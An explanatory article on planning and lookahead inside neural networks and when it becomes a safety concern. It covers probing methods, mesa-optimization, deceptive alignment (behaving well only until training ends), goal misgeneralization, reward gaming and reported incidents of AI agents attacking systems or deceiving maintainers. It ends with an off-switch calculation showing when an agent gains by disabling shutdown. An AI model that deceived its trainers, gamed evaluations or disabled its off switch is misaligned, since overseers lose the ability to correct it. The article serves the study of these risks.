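# Internal planning and lookahead in neural networks, and when they become a safety concern

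## What planning inside a neural network means and how researchers look for it

Internal planning is planning that a neural network does in its intermediate calculations, before it produces any output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to improve its outputs. The network passes an input, such as a chess position or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. Programmers don't write a planning routine into most networks, but since 2024 several research groups have reported networks that compute future moves or words in their activations and use them to choose the current one.

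Researchers study planning partly because it may be what lets a system solve long problems, and partly because it worries them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that hidden planning mechanisms could let a model pursue goals nobody intended. How serious that worry is depends first on what counts as planning and whether anyone can detect it.

### Where the planning happens

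Chess engines are the clearest example of planning that people wrote by hand. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest engines, contains a neural network that takes a position and assigns a probability to every legal move. A handwritten algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search tries out many sequences of moves, using the network to choose which branches to explore, and then selects a move. The part of the code that plans is therefore easy to identify. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Leela imitates, works the same way, and its programmers supplied the rules of the game. DeepMind's later system MuZero learns its own model of the game but still runs a handwritten search over it.

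A language model can also plan in text. When asked to organise a trip, for example, it can write out the steps, which then become part of the input it uses to continue. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, serves as memory outside the network. People can inspect it, but it may not fully reflect the computation behind the answer.

Internal planning leaves no code or text to inspect. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela's tree search and studied the network alone, using one forward pass per position. The network still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Either it plays that well without looking ahead, or it does some lookahead within that single pass. A system could also plan in more than one place at once. With tree search on, Leela runs its network repeatedly, and each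 run may contain lookahead of its own.

### Plan, lookahead, search

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, so a list of moves counts even if the network never compared it with an alternative. Search is a process that generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the one with the highest value. Lookahead falls between the two. It means using predicted future steps to choose the present one, and a single line of play is enough. Jenner and colleagues tested for this kind of lookahead in chess and left open whether the network compares several lines.

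Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The system must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. This is looser than the usual definition in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, where planning normally means consulting an explicit model of the environment. Their networks were model-free, meaning they were trained by reward alone with no built-in model, so the definition requires only that the network predict consequences in some way.

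The two sets of definitions can classify the same network differently. A network that stores a sequence of moves and follows it has a plan by Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, but it fails Bush and colleagues' second condition if it never evaluates that sequence. The difference matters because the two groups studied the same type of network on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and disagree about whether it searches.

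Predicting consequences requires a world model, meaning whatever a system uses to work out what follows from its actions. In a chess program, the world model is the rules of chess. It is harder to identify in a trained network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a test. A simple function, such as a weighted sum, must be able to turn the network's activations into a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the world might be a real living room and the model the robot's position on a floor plan. To count as learned, the model must also be impossible to extract from the raw camera image with an equally simple function, since otherwise it was already in the data. The test covers only the present state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could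 pass the test and still be unable to predict the consequences of its actions, as a planner must.

The planning horizon is how far ahead a plan extends, in steps or time. It doesn't have to be fixed. A network that Bush and colleagues trained on a small version of Pac-Man seemed to plan a path as far as some target, such as a pill or an edible ghost, however many steps away that was.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

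Suppose a game lasts two moves. Going left gives 1 point immediately and none afterwards, and going right gives 0 points immediately and 10 on the next move. A player who looks one step ahead compares 1 with 0 and goes left, while a player who looks two steps ahead compares totals of 1 and 10 and goes right. But a player who has memorised "go right" without predicting anything plays the same way as the two-step planner.

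An experimenter can try to separate the planner from the memoriser by changing the payoffs. If the 10 is moved to the left, the planner switches sides and the memoriser does not. This test detects the crudest rule but not a better one, such as "go to the side with the largest number on it". That rule agrees with the planner on most boards and differs only on unusual ones, for example when left has 6 and then 6 while right has 0 and then 10. A table with an entry for every possible board would never differ from the planner. Li and colleagues make the same point with noughts and crosses: a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next board perfectly, but it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

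Good play in unfamiliar positions is some evidence of planning, because no lookup table covers all of chess or Sokoban. Improvement with extra time is also evidence. The Sokoban networks solve more levels when researchers make them wait a few steps before moving, as one would expect if they were planning. But a complicated set of learned heuristics might produce the same pattern, so Bush and colleagues treated the question as open until they had examined the network's internals.

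Language models can produce the same output through different mechanisms. Earlier work found evidence that Claude, Anthropic's language model, solves a rhyming task by choosing the rhyme word first and working backwards. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B completes the same task by improvising, with no sign of an intermediate plan.

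### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small model, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train to read one piece of information out of a network's activations. For the two-move game, they would record the activations at the first move on thousands of boards, label each recording with the second move the network went on to make, and fit a probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new boards, the activations carry information about the second move. Researchers also need controls, because the probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw puzzle board, and Jenner and colleagues trained them on a copy of the chess network with random weights. In both cases, probes trained on the real activations predicted far better. Even then, as Taufeeque and colleagues stress, a successful probe doesn't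 show that the network uses the information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three families of language models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) that could read the coming rhyme of a couplet at the break between its two lines. Of all the models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the second line. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

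Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information held at a particular place in its activations. Researchers run the network on a "corrupted" input that differs from the original in some detail and save its activations. Then they run the original input again, but overwrite the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the output changes a lot, that place held information that the network needed and that differed between the two inputs. In the two-move game, a useful corruption would delete the 10 and leave the immediate payoffs alone, so that only a system sensitive to the second move would react. If the inputs differ too much, patching almost anywhere has an effect, and researchers can learn little about planning from the result. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes to each chess position and kept those that altered the strong network's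 preferred move but barely affected a weaker network, reasoning that shallow heuristics would miss them. Patching identifies a location and measures the size of its effect, but researchers need further work to establish what the information there means.

Ablation deletes a component, typically by setting its output to zero, and measures how much the network's performance suffers. Deletion can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, where it may fail for reasons unrelated to the component's function. How the damage compares with that from other ablations therefore matters more than its raw size. Jenner and colleagues zeroed one entry in the chess network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between squares, and compared the effect with that of zeroing the other 4,095 entries in the same component together. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because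 another part of the network may carry the same information.

Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction to see whether behaviour follows. The direction often comes from a probe. If a probe p computes its score from the activations h as p·h, then adding a multiple of p to h raises the score. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest edit that lifts the score to a target α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

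If α is too small, steering changes nothing, and if it is too large, the activations leave their normal range and the puzzle-playing network starts to act at random. Bush and colleagues also pushed the activations in random directions as a control. If steering works and the control does not, the network acts on the plan that the probe reads. Steering can't show where the plan came from, because a network that had recalled it from memory would respond in the same way as one that had just worked it out.

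Taufeeque and colleagues combine probing and steering in their definition of a "causally represented plan." A simple model must be able to predict future actions from the activations, and editing the activations must change the actions as that model predicts. Meeting both requirements is good evidence for two of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set, that the network forms plans and that the plans influence its actions. The third condition, that the network evaluates its plans, is much harder to show. Bush and colleagues relied mainly on watching decoded plans change during the computation, with better routes replacing unworkable ones, and they call this evidence qualitative. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value attached to each plan and did not find one.

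### Whether a network without recurrence can plan

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so it can spend more computation on a hard problem by running for longer, whereas a feedforward network sends each input once through a fixed number of layers. Whether feedforward networks can plan at all came into dispute after Carlsmith (2021) published *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a set of outside comments on a draft report that treats planning as one ingredient of danger from AI. Carlsmith thought a feedforward network could, in principle, do whatever people do when they plan a trip or work out how to fell a tree, but Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, doubted it.

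Garfinkel compared AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with and without its tree search. With the search, AlphaGo simulates the results of different plays to reach a better decision. Without it, the network outputs the move it learned to produce in training, and it can't be set to compute for longer. Garfinkel considers an important mark of a planner to be that its decisions can keep improving without further learning. Garfinkel also allowed a looser sense of the word, in which one forward pass carries out something roughly equivalent to tree search. But planning takes many steps in sequence, the number of layers limits the number of steps, and eight layers did not seem nearly enough. Another participant answered that most of the benefit of search comes from the first few positions examined, so the limit might matter less than Garfinkel supposed.

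Carlsmith agreed that he meant the looser sense, in which a system plans when something like simulation takes place and the output depends on it in the right way. He illustrated the difference by imagining a system that receives the same input twice. As he understood Garfinkel's conception, a planner could do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time. His own conception did not require this ability. He agreed that shallow networks would struggle to plan in either sense, and that a system able to improve its own policy without new data is the more worrying kind.

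Later experiments partly support both views. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a feedforward network on Sokoban and found that a probe could decode its future box movements about as well as those of a recurrent network. The plan became more accurate through the early and middle layers, but it did not improve from one move to the next because the network recomputed the plan from scratch each time. Bush and colleagues report similar, preliminary results from a feedforward network of 24 blocks. Probes for box movements grew more accurate until about the tenth block, and probes for the player's movements until about the sixteenth. Steering changed what the network did. A feedforward network of moderate depth can therefore hold a plan, refine it between layers and act on it, which comes close to what Carlsmith means by planning. It still cannot use extra time, and it does not plan by Garfinkel's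 stricter standard.

### Heuristics that approximate search

Both sides of that exchange treat simulation as something a network either runs or does not. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay about trained networks that run optimization processes of their own, takes a middle position by comparing such a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster relies on heuristics instead of working through a tree of variations, but years of working through such trees shaped those heuristics, and the move often matches what a proper search would have found. On this view, a network's computation can approximate search, and even contain fragments of it, without being search.

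The argument is that textbook search would be an inefficient use of a network's layers. A feedforward network cannot call the same routine repeatedly, so it would need a new copy of the search algorithm in layer after layer. A network that used its n layers for n steps of tree search would probably play worse than one that used them for good heuristics. The essay also cites AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, which had an estimated rating of 3055 without its tree search, above the best human players. It acknowledges that the network might achieve this either by simulating moves or by using heuristics good enough to replace simulation.

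If the essay is right, researchers should not expect to find a tidy search module or a sharp threshold between networks that search and networks that do not. One of its testable predictions is that a network trained on small optimization problems, such as packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of limited capacity, will not rediscover the standard algorithm. One reader objected that it might if it had more layers than the problem has steps. The Sokoban findings do not settle whether the essay is right, because a plan that improves from layer to layer could come from search or from a stack of heuristics that each correct the one before. The case for search is strongest in the recurrent Sokoban networks, but the argument does not cover them because, according to the essay, its reasoning would need rethinking for architectures with more recurrence.

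The shortage of steps limits only a single forward pass. A language model that writes down intermediate results and reads them back can take as many steps as it has room to write. The essay therefore treats language models that keep a lasting memory and plan on a written scratchpad as a greater concern than any planning a present-day network could do within one forward pass.

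## The theoretical case that learned planning is a risk

Training a neural network is a kind of search through possible weights for those that score well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would follow if this search found a network that itself searches. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Planning algorithms and the training algorithm are both optimizers in this sense.

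Whether something is an optimizer depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did that. Image classifiers are generally similar, because training has tuned them to label pictures accurately, but they don't search for anything themselves.

### A network with its own objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that does search a mesa-optimizer. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", because the network sits one level below the training algorithm. The term covers the whole network and does not mean a separate agent hidden inside it. A mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective, the criterion by which it chooses among candidate plans. Programmers write the training objective (the "base objective"), but nobody writes the mesa-objective. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good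 scores during training. If the network computes the best policy for its own objective, the two levels fit together like this:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Training selects the weights whose policy scores highest on the training objective, O_base. The network then selects the policy that scores highest on its own objective, O_mesa. Training scores only the resulting behaviour, so it shapes O_mesa indirectly.

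Networks with different objectives can earn the same reward in training. Suppose a network is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first goes to a door and the second goes to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the second network pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not in general.

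Training sometimes fails to distinguish two objectives even when the training data could in principle be used to do so. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light. The timing shows that the reward depends on the lamp. But training selects on behaviour, and a network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can.

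Pseudo-alignment may even have an advantage, since a proxy can take less computation to pursue than the intended objective. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as an analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

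"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the mismatch between the training objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. It distinguishes this from the outer alignment problem, in which the training objective fails to capture what the programmers want.

### When training might favour search

Noughts and crosses needs no search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off when situations are so varied that most of them are new. They sketch the reason in a small model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching whenever it runs, and divide the rest among the N situations as ready-made rules. Each situation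 then benefits from

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. The ready-made rules get thinner as N grows. The searching does not, because the network can devote all of it to the situation at hand. To put illustrative numbers on this, let P be 100 and let each bit of search cost training 10 bits. With 2 kinds of situation, spending everything on rules gives each one 50 bits, while spending everything on search gives 10. With 50 kinds, rules give 2 bits and search still gives 10. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

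They list several other conditions that favour search:

- **Pressure for short solutions.** A general method for solving mazes can take less space to store than every turn of one long maze.
- **Memory.** A network that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a search.
- **People in the task.** Predicting people means reasoning about how they pursue goals, and a network might reuse that machinery to pursue goals of its own.

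Other conditions make a network less likely to learn search. Limiting the computation per output favours rules worked out in advance. A network that is already paired with a handwritten search, as in Leela Chess Zero, gains less from learning its own. Training also proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place.

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues were confident that no existing system was a dangerous mesa-optimizer, though researchers have since proposed a Sokoban-playing network as an example of a harmless one. Large language models now meet several of the conditions thought to favour mesa-optimizers, since they handle a wide range of tasks, learn from human-written text, and can use written reasoning as memory. This makes the hypothesis more relevant to them, but it is not evidence that they search internally.

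### Why a wrong objective can be worse than a wrong habit

A robot that learned to clean floors might be moved to a house full of potted plants. If it learned only the habit of vacuuming floors, it will vacuum the floor and leave the plants alone. Hubinger and colleagues consider a robot whose objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the floor was the easiest source of dust, so this robot cleaned as well as the first. In the new house, it may find that the soil in the plant pots is a better source. This can happen even if no training example contained a plant pot, because a planner judges each possible action by its predicted effect on the objective.

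A more accurate world model, which engineers would normally welcome, can make a robot's behaviour worse. Another of their imagined robots has the objective of minimizing the amount of stuff in existence, and its world model wrongly represents the dirt it removes as destroyed. It cleans well only because of that error. If it later learns where the dirt goes, it will stop cleaning and look for something that does reduce the amount of stuff.

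A habit can also do harm in a new setting, but only a planner can find another way to reach its objective when the first is blocked. Some of these alternatives, such as preventing people from switching it off, would serve many different objectives. The damage a planner can do still depends on its world model and the actions available to it, so a chess network with the wrong objective can only play bad chess. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about objectives and search procedures that carry over to the real world.

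### Good behaviour that lasts only as long as training

The most serious case Hubinger and colleagues describe is a network whose plans take account of its own training. They illustrate it with a 3×3 grid and five episodes. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the network's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The training algorithm can change the weights only after each of the first two episodes. If the network goes to B in a training episode, the algorithm replaces its objective with reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three episodes. A planner that has all this information will therefore go to A until training ends, which they call deceptive alignment.

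"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that deceptive alignment requires three things. The network's objective must extend past changes to its weights, since otherwise it gains nothing by setting that objective aside now. The network must also represent the fact that training is selecting for some objective, and have an idea of what that objective is. Finally, it must predict, correctly or not, that the threat of modification will end, since otherwise it has no reason to wait.

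During training, such a network may behave the same as one with the intended objective, so tests of behaviour cannot tell them apart. Once it behaves well for this reason, training also puts little pressure on its objective to change, so the objective may become fixed. Hiding from the network when training ends might not help either. In the grid example, a network that cannot tell which episode it is in still does best by going to B at random some of the time.

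However, watching for the right moment takes computation that the network could have spent on the task, which gives a network with the intended objective an advantage. Training might also give the network the intended objective before it has learned what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues could not say which effect would be stronger, and called their analysis speculative.

### Experiments in which agents pursued the wrong goal

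*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments on a related failure. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues trained feedforward networks on video games with automatically generated levels, then changed one feature of the levels and watched what the agents did.

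In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Putting the coin in a random position in just 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to do this.

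The same thing happened in a maze where the agent, a mouse, had always found its cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area around it. Another version rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

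In a fourth game, an agent treated a means as an end. It needed keys to open chests and earned points only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

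Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell this failure from plain incompetence. They compare how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable the path is if the agent is following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent travelling to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. Because the method uses only behaviour, it cannot distinguish a planner from a rule-follower.

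One result suggests that the CoinRun agent was following a rule rather than planning. The agent was trained both to choose actions and to estimate future reward. Its estimate was highest when it stood next to the wall at the end of the level, so a planner that chose actions by that estimate would have stayed there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The rule "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" describes this behavior well and requires no search. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

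Later work has mostly confirmed the failure and looked for remedies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin after practising without reward on levels where the coin had been moved. These results are encouraging, but both remedies relied on varying the coin's position, which the researchers knew was the misleading clue. Developers of a more general system may not know which clue to vary.

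### If a network is a bundle of heuristics

The argument of Hubinger and colleagues assumes that a network has an objective, which could be the wrong one. If *Clarifying mesa-optimization* is right that networks approximate search with heuristics, they may not have an objective at all. Each heuristic might serve a different end, as with the parasite-infected ant described in *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of arguments that AI systems will seize control. The ant forages and mates like other ants, but every night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it and so complete the parasite's life cycle. All of this behaviour can't be predicted from a single goal. The CoinRun agent is a milder example, since its actions and its estimates of reward favoured different places.

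Hubinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that their underlying worry is a system that consistently pushes towards something unsafe. They assume that search makes this likely, but acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. The experiments support their caution, because the CoinRun agent ran competently to the wrong place with no sign of searching.

The danger of competent behaviour aimed at the wrong thing therefore remains, but the objection weakens the prediction that a network will find new ways to reach its goal. A set of rules for moving right works only against obstacles that some rule covers, although a large enough set can cover a great deal, as the strength of chess and Go networks without tree search suggests.

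### Whether planning implies a lasting goal

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that future AI systems will plan and overcome obstacles, but doubts that their goals will stay the same from one task to the next. A language model might plan a meeting for one user and then an investigation for a scientist, taking each goal from the request. The fact that a model pursues some goal in every task does not imply that it pursues the same goal in all of them.

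Deceptive alignment depends on the stronger claim, because a network can put off pursuing its own objective until after training only if that objective persists. The essay argues that a persistent objective would give the network extra work that doesn't improve its score. The network would have to derive helpful behaviour from the objective and keep checking for a chance to stop behaving helpfully.

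Defenders of the deceptive alignment argument answer that a huge number of long-term goals would lead a network to behave well in training, and that very few of those goals are what the developers intended. The essay responds with a parody by Quintin Pope. Countless image generators could draw a llama in their early layers and erase it before producing the requested picture, but nobody treats their number as a reason to expect a trained generator to do this. Counting possible goals is informative only if there is already some reason to expect the network to have a lasting goal.

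One commenter on the essay thinks even temporary goals could be dangerous. In the commenter's example, a typo in a page of text happens to give one copy of a model a harmful goal. That copy could break into other computers, start more copies and give each of them the same page, so the goal would persist in the text even though it was never in the weights. The commenter adds that a system able to hack could prolong its episode indefinitely, but agrees that deceptive alignment, as the essay describes it, requires preferences that reach beyond the episode.

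Another commenter asks whether harmlessness is a lasting goal, since a model that avoids causing harm whatever the prompt seems to have a constant preference about outcomes. The author replies that harmlessness could act as a filter on the options the model considers, without the model representing a harm-free world as a target. The commenter sees little difference between filtering out harmful options and preferring that harm not occur. Even if the commenter is right, developers intend this preference, so it is evidence that training can produce a lasting preference but not that training tends to produce an unintended one.

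The essay's objection is strongest against the idea of a network that hides one goal across many unrelated tasks. It is weaker against the idea of a system that forms a bad plan within a single long task, and the author agrees that long enough training episodes increase the risk.

### Harm without search

An agent can also learn to do harm without planning it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) considers agents that receive a reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking a rule raises the reward by 10, the penalty is 50 and the monitor catches one violation in ten. The expected penalty is then 5, so the agent gains 5 on average by breaking the rule. Reward training will strengthen that behaviour whether the agent planned it or found it by chance.

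Baum offers this as an explanation for an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite safety instructions that it appeared to understand. He also argues that agents can learn to obey safety rules in situations that resemble alignment training and ignore them during other tasks. A learned association between certain situations and good behaviour could produce this pattern without any objective that outlasts the episode, though from outside it would look much like deceptive alignment. Good behaviour in tests followed by bad behaviour in use is therefore not enough to show that a network has been planning around its training.

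This objection means that checking networks for internal search would miss some dangerous systems, but it doesn't refute the claim that planning increases the harm a wrong objective can do.

### Christiano's warning and a more sceptical view

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Speaking of the next three years, he told the audience, "I think there is a high risk of an AI takeover." *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth and people would be powerless to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated the risk over the next year as closer to 10% than to 1%.

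The warning rests largely on how developers train these systems. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation and used a false identity to win over the software's maintainer. He expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

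Exploiting a flaw in the scoring is mainly an outer alignment problem, because the model does what training selected it to do. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored badly once the coin had moved. Christiano also makes a point that is closer to deceptive alignment. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a later lecture in which he said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This is evidence for one of the three requirements that Hubinger and colleagues set, that the system represents what it is being selected for, but it does not establish that the system has a lasting objective of its own.

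Rohin Shah, who leads work on advanced AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and proposed the term "goal misgeneralization", is less pessimistic. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He accepted that systems might generalize badly when they become powerful enough to take over, but he expected problems to become visible beforehand. He also thought researchers could already make progress, by trial and error, on supervising systems more capable than people and on understanding their internals. Wiblin pushed back, and they discussed why success in aligning current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones.

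Shah gave the interview in December 2025, before the cyberattack that Baum analyses and the evaluation that Christiano described. Both incidents fit Shah's expectation that problems would show up early. Whether early warnings are enough depends on whether developers' corrections fix the underlying tendency or mainly teach models to behave well when someone is checking.

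## The argument that danger depends on what the plans cover

A chess network that looks ahead is harmless because it models only the board and the rules for moving pieces, and it can only plan and output chess moves. According to a common argument in AI safety, lookahead becomes dangerous when a system can also model and act on the machine it runs on, the people who supervise it and the physical world.

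The reach of a plan is the part of the world that the plan takes into account and can act on. A system may model the world well but have no way to act on it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call the range of actions open to a system its "affordances", and give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A system can also affect things that its plans don't take into account. A factory robot can crush someone's hand, but it can't plan to if its world model contains no people.

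The argument distinguishes harm that a system plans from the harm other technology does when it fails. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not act to prevent the cleanup. A planner whose world model includes the people trying to stop it could work against them. Carlsmith expects people to contain the harm from systems that do not seek power, because such systems have only the power they started with and do not resist correction.

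### From the task to the physical world

The narrowest plans cover only the task itself. A chess program represents positions and legal moves, and it acts by moving pieces. A harmful plan could cause nothing worse than an odd result on the board, and the players can start another game. This limit comes from the program's design, and another system with the same task might plan more widely. In the online discussion *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one participant imagines asking a general-purpose system for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The system advises the user to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the system knows about his affair and loses on purpose.

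An agent that writes code or uses the web has to represent the surrounding software, including files, accounts, permissions and other programs. It acts through commands and network requests. By following a harmful plan, it could obtain passwords, copy itself, or raise its score by editing the program that grades it. Bengio and colleagues mention that a leading developer has already seen one model try and fail to take control of its own reward. Administrators can restore deleted files from a backup, but they can't recall stolen data or be certain they have found every copy of a program.

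A system that plans about its hardware must represent itself as running on particular machines that need electricity and that people can unplug. It may not need physical access to act on them, because software already controls power settings, cooling and the allocation of processors in a data centre. A harmful plan could get the system more computing power or keep it running longer. Engineers can cut the power and replace broken parts, provided they know which machines are involved and the system has not copied itself elsewhere.

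A plan that covers people must represent what they know, what they want and how they are likely to react. The system can act through messages and payments, and it could gain money, labour or the approval of supervisors who would otherwise stop it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, gives three examples of AI output changing what people did:

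- A legal team filed a court document that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.
- A professor insisted on failing students after ChatGPT wrongly identified their papers as its own work.
- A woman lost 830,000 euros because AI-generated photos and news articles convinced her that she was dating an actor.

In these cases, text and images were enough to influence people, but no AI system planned to manipulate anyone. ChatGPT's answers about the court cases and the papers were errors, and people planned the fraud. People can correct a false belief once someone notices it, but a plan aimed at supervisors is harder to undo because it targets the people responsible for noticing problems.

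Plans with the widest scope cover the physical world, so the system must represent how objects, buildings and living things respond to its actions. It can act through robots, vehicles, laboratory equipment and industrial controls, or through people who do the work for it. A system following a harmful plan could gain energy, factories and protection from interference. Much of the damage, such as deaths and extinctions, would be permanent.

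A system does not have to acquire these kinds of reach in order. A driverless car acts in the physical world, but its plans cover only the road. It may represent a pedestrian as something that could step off the kerb, without representing the people who could recall the car. A chatbot can influence people even if it does not represent any hardware as under its control. What a system can represent and do is therefore more informative than whether it has a body.

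### Why an agent might disable its off switch

Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same intermediate goals are useful for pursuing very different final goals. Bengio and colleagues list self-preservation, self-improvement, and control over the environment and knowledge of it. An agent therefore does not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. Carlsmith similarly defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, and power-seeking as the attempt to gain or keep it.

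A small example shows how the incentive arises. An agent earns 1 point for every step it works on a task that lasts T steps. After step 4, its operator will switch it off with probability 0.5. The agent can prevent this by spending one step on disabling the switch, during which it earns nothing. If it leaves the switch alone, it earns 4 points for certain and has an even chance of earning the other T − 4. Its expected scores are:

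- Leaving the switch alone: 4 + 0.5(T − 4)
- Disabling the switch: T − 1

| Length of task (T) | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 12 | 19 |

Disabling the switch pays only when the task lasts more than 6 steps. More generally, if the operator may switch the agent off after step k with probability p, and disabling the switch takes c steps, disabling pays when

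T > k + c/p

The threshold is higher when shutdown is less likely. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the task must last more than 14 steps before the agent gains by interfering.

An agent whose world model omits the switch never chooses to disable it, however long the task. It expects T points if it works throughout and T − 1 if it spends a step on an action that seems to have no effect. An agent therefore disables the switch only if it has both a wide reach and a long planning horizon.

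The result also depends on how likely the operator is to notice tampering and on the agent's objective. If the operator notices an attempt to disable the switch with probability q and shuts the agent down at once, before it has earned any points, then disabling the switch earns (1 − q)(T − 1) points on average. In a 20-step task, this beats leaving the switch alone only if q is below about 0.37. If the operator instead credited the agent with its remaining points after a shutdown, the agent would expect T points from leaving the switch alone, so it would have no reason to disable it. Instrumental convergence therefore describes an incentive that many objectives create but that designers can sometimes remove.

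The calculation applies only to agents that plan. An agent could also disable the switch by chance, and reward training could then strengthen that behavior, so a narrow world model rules out only planned interference.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

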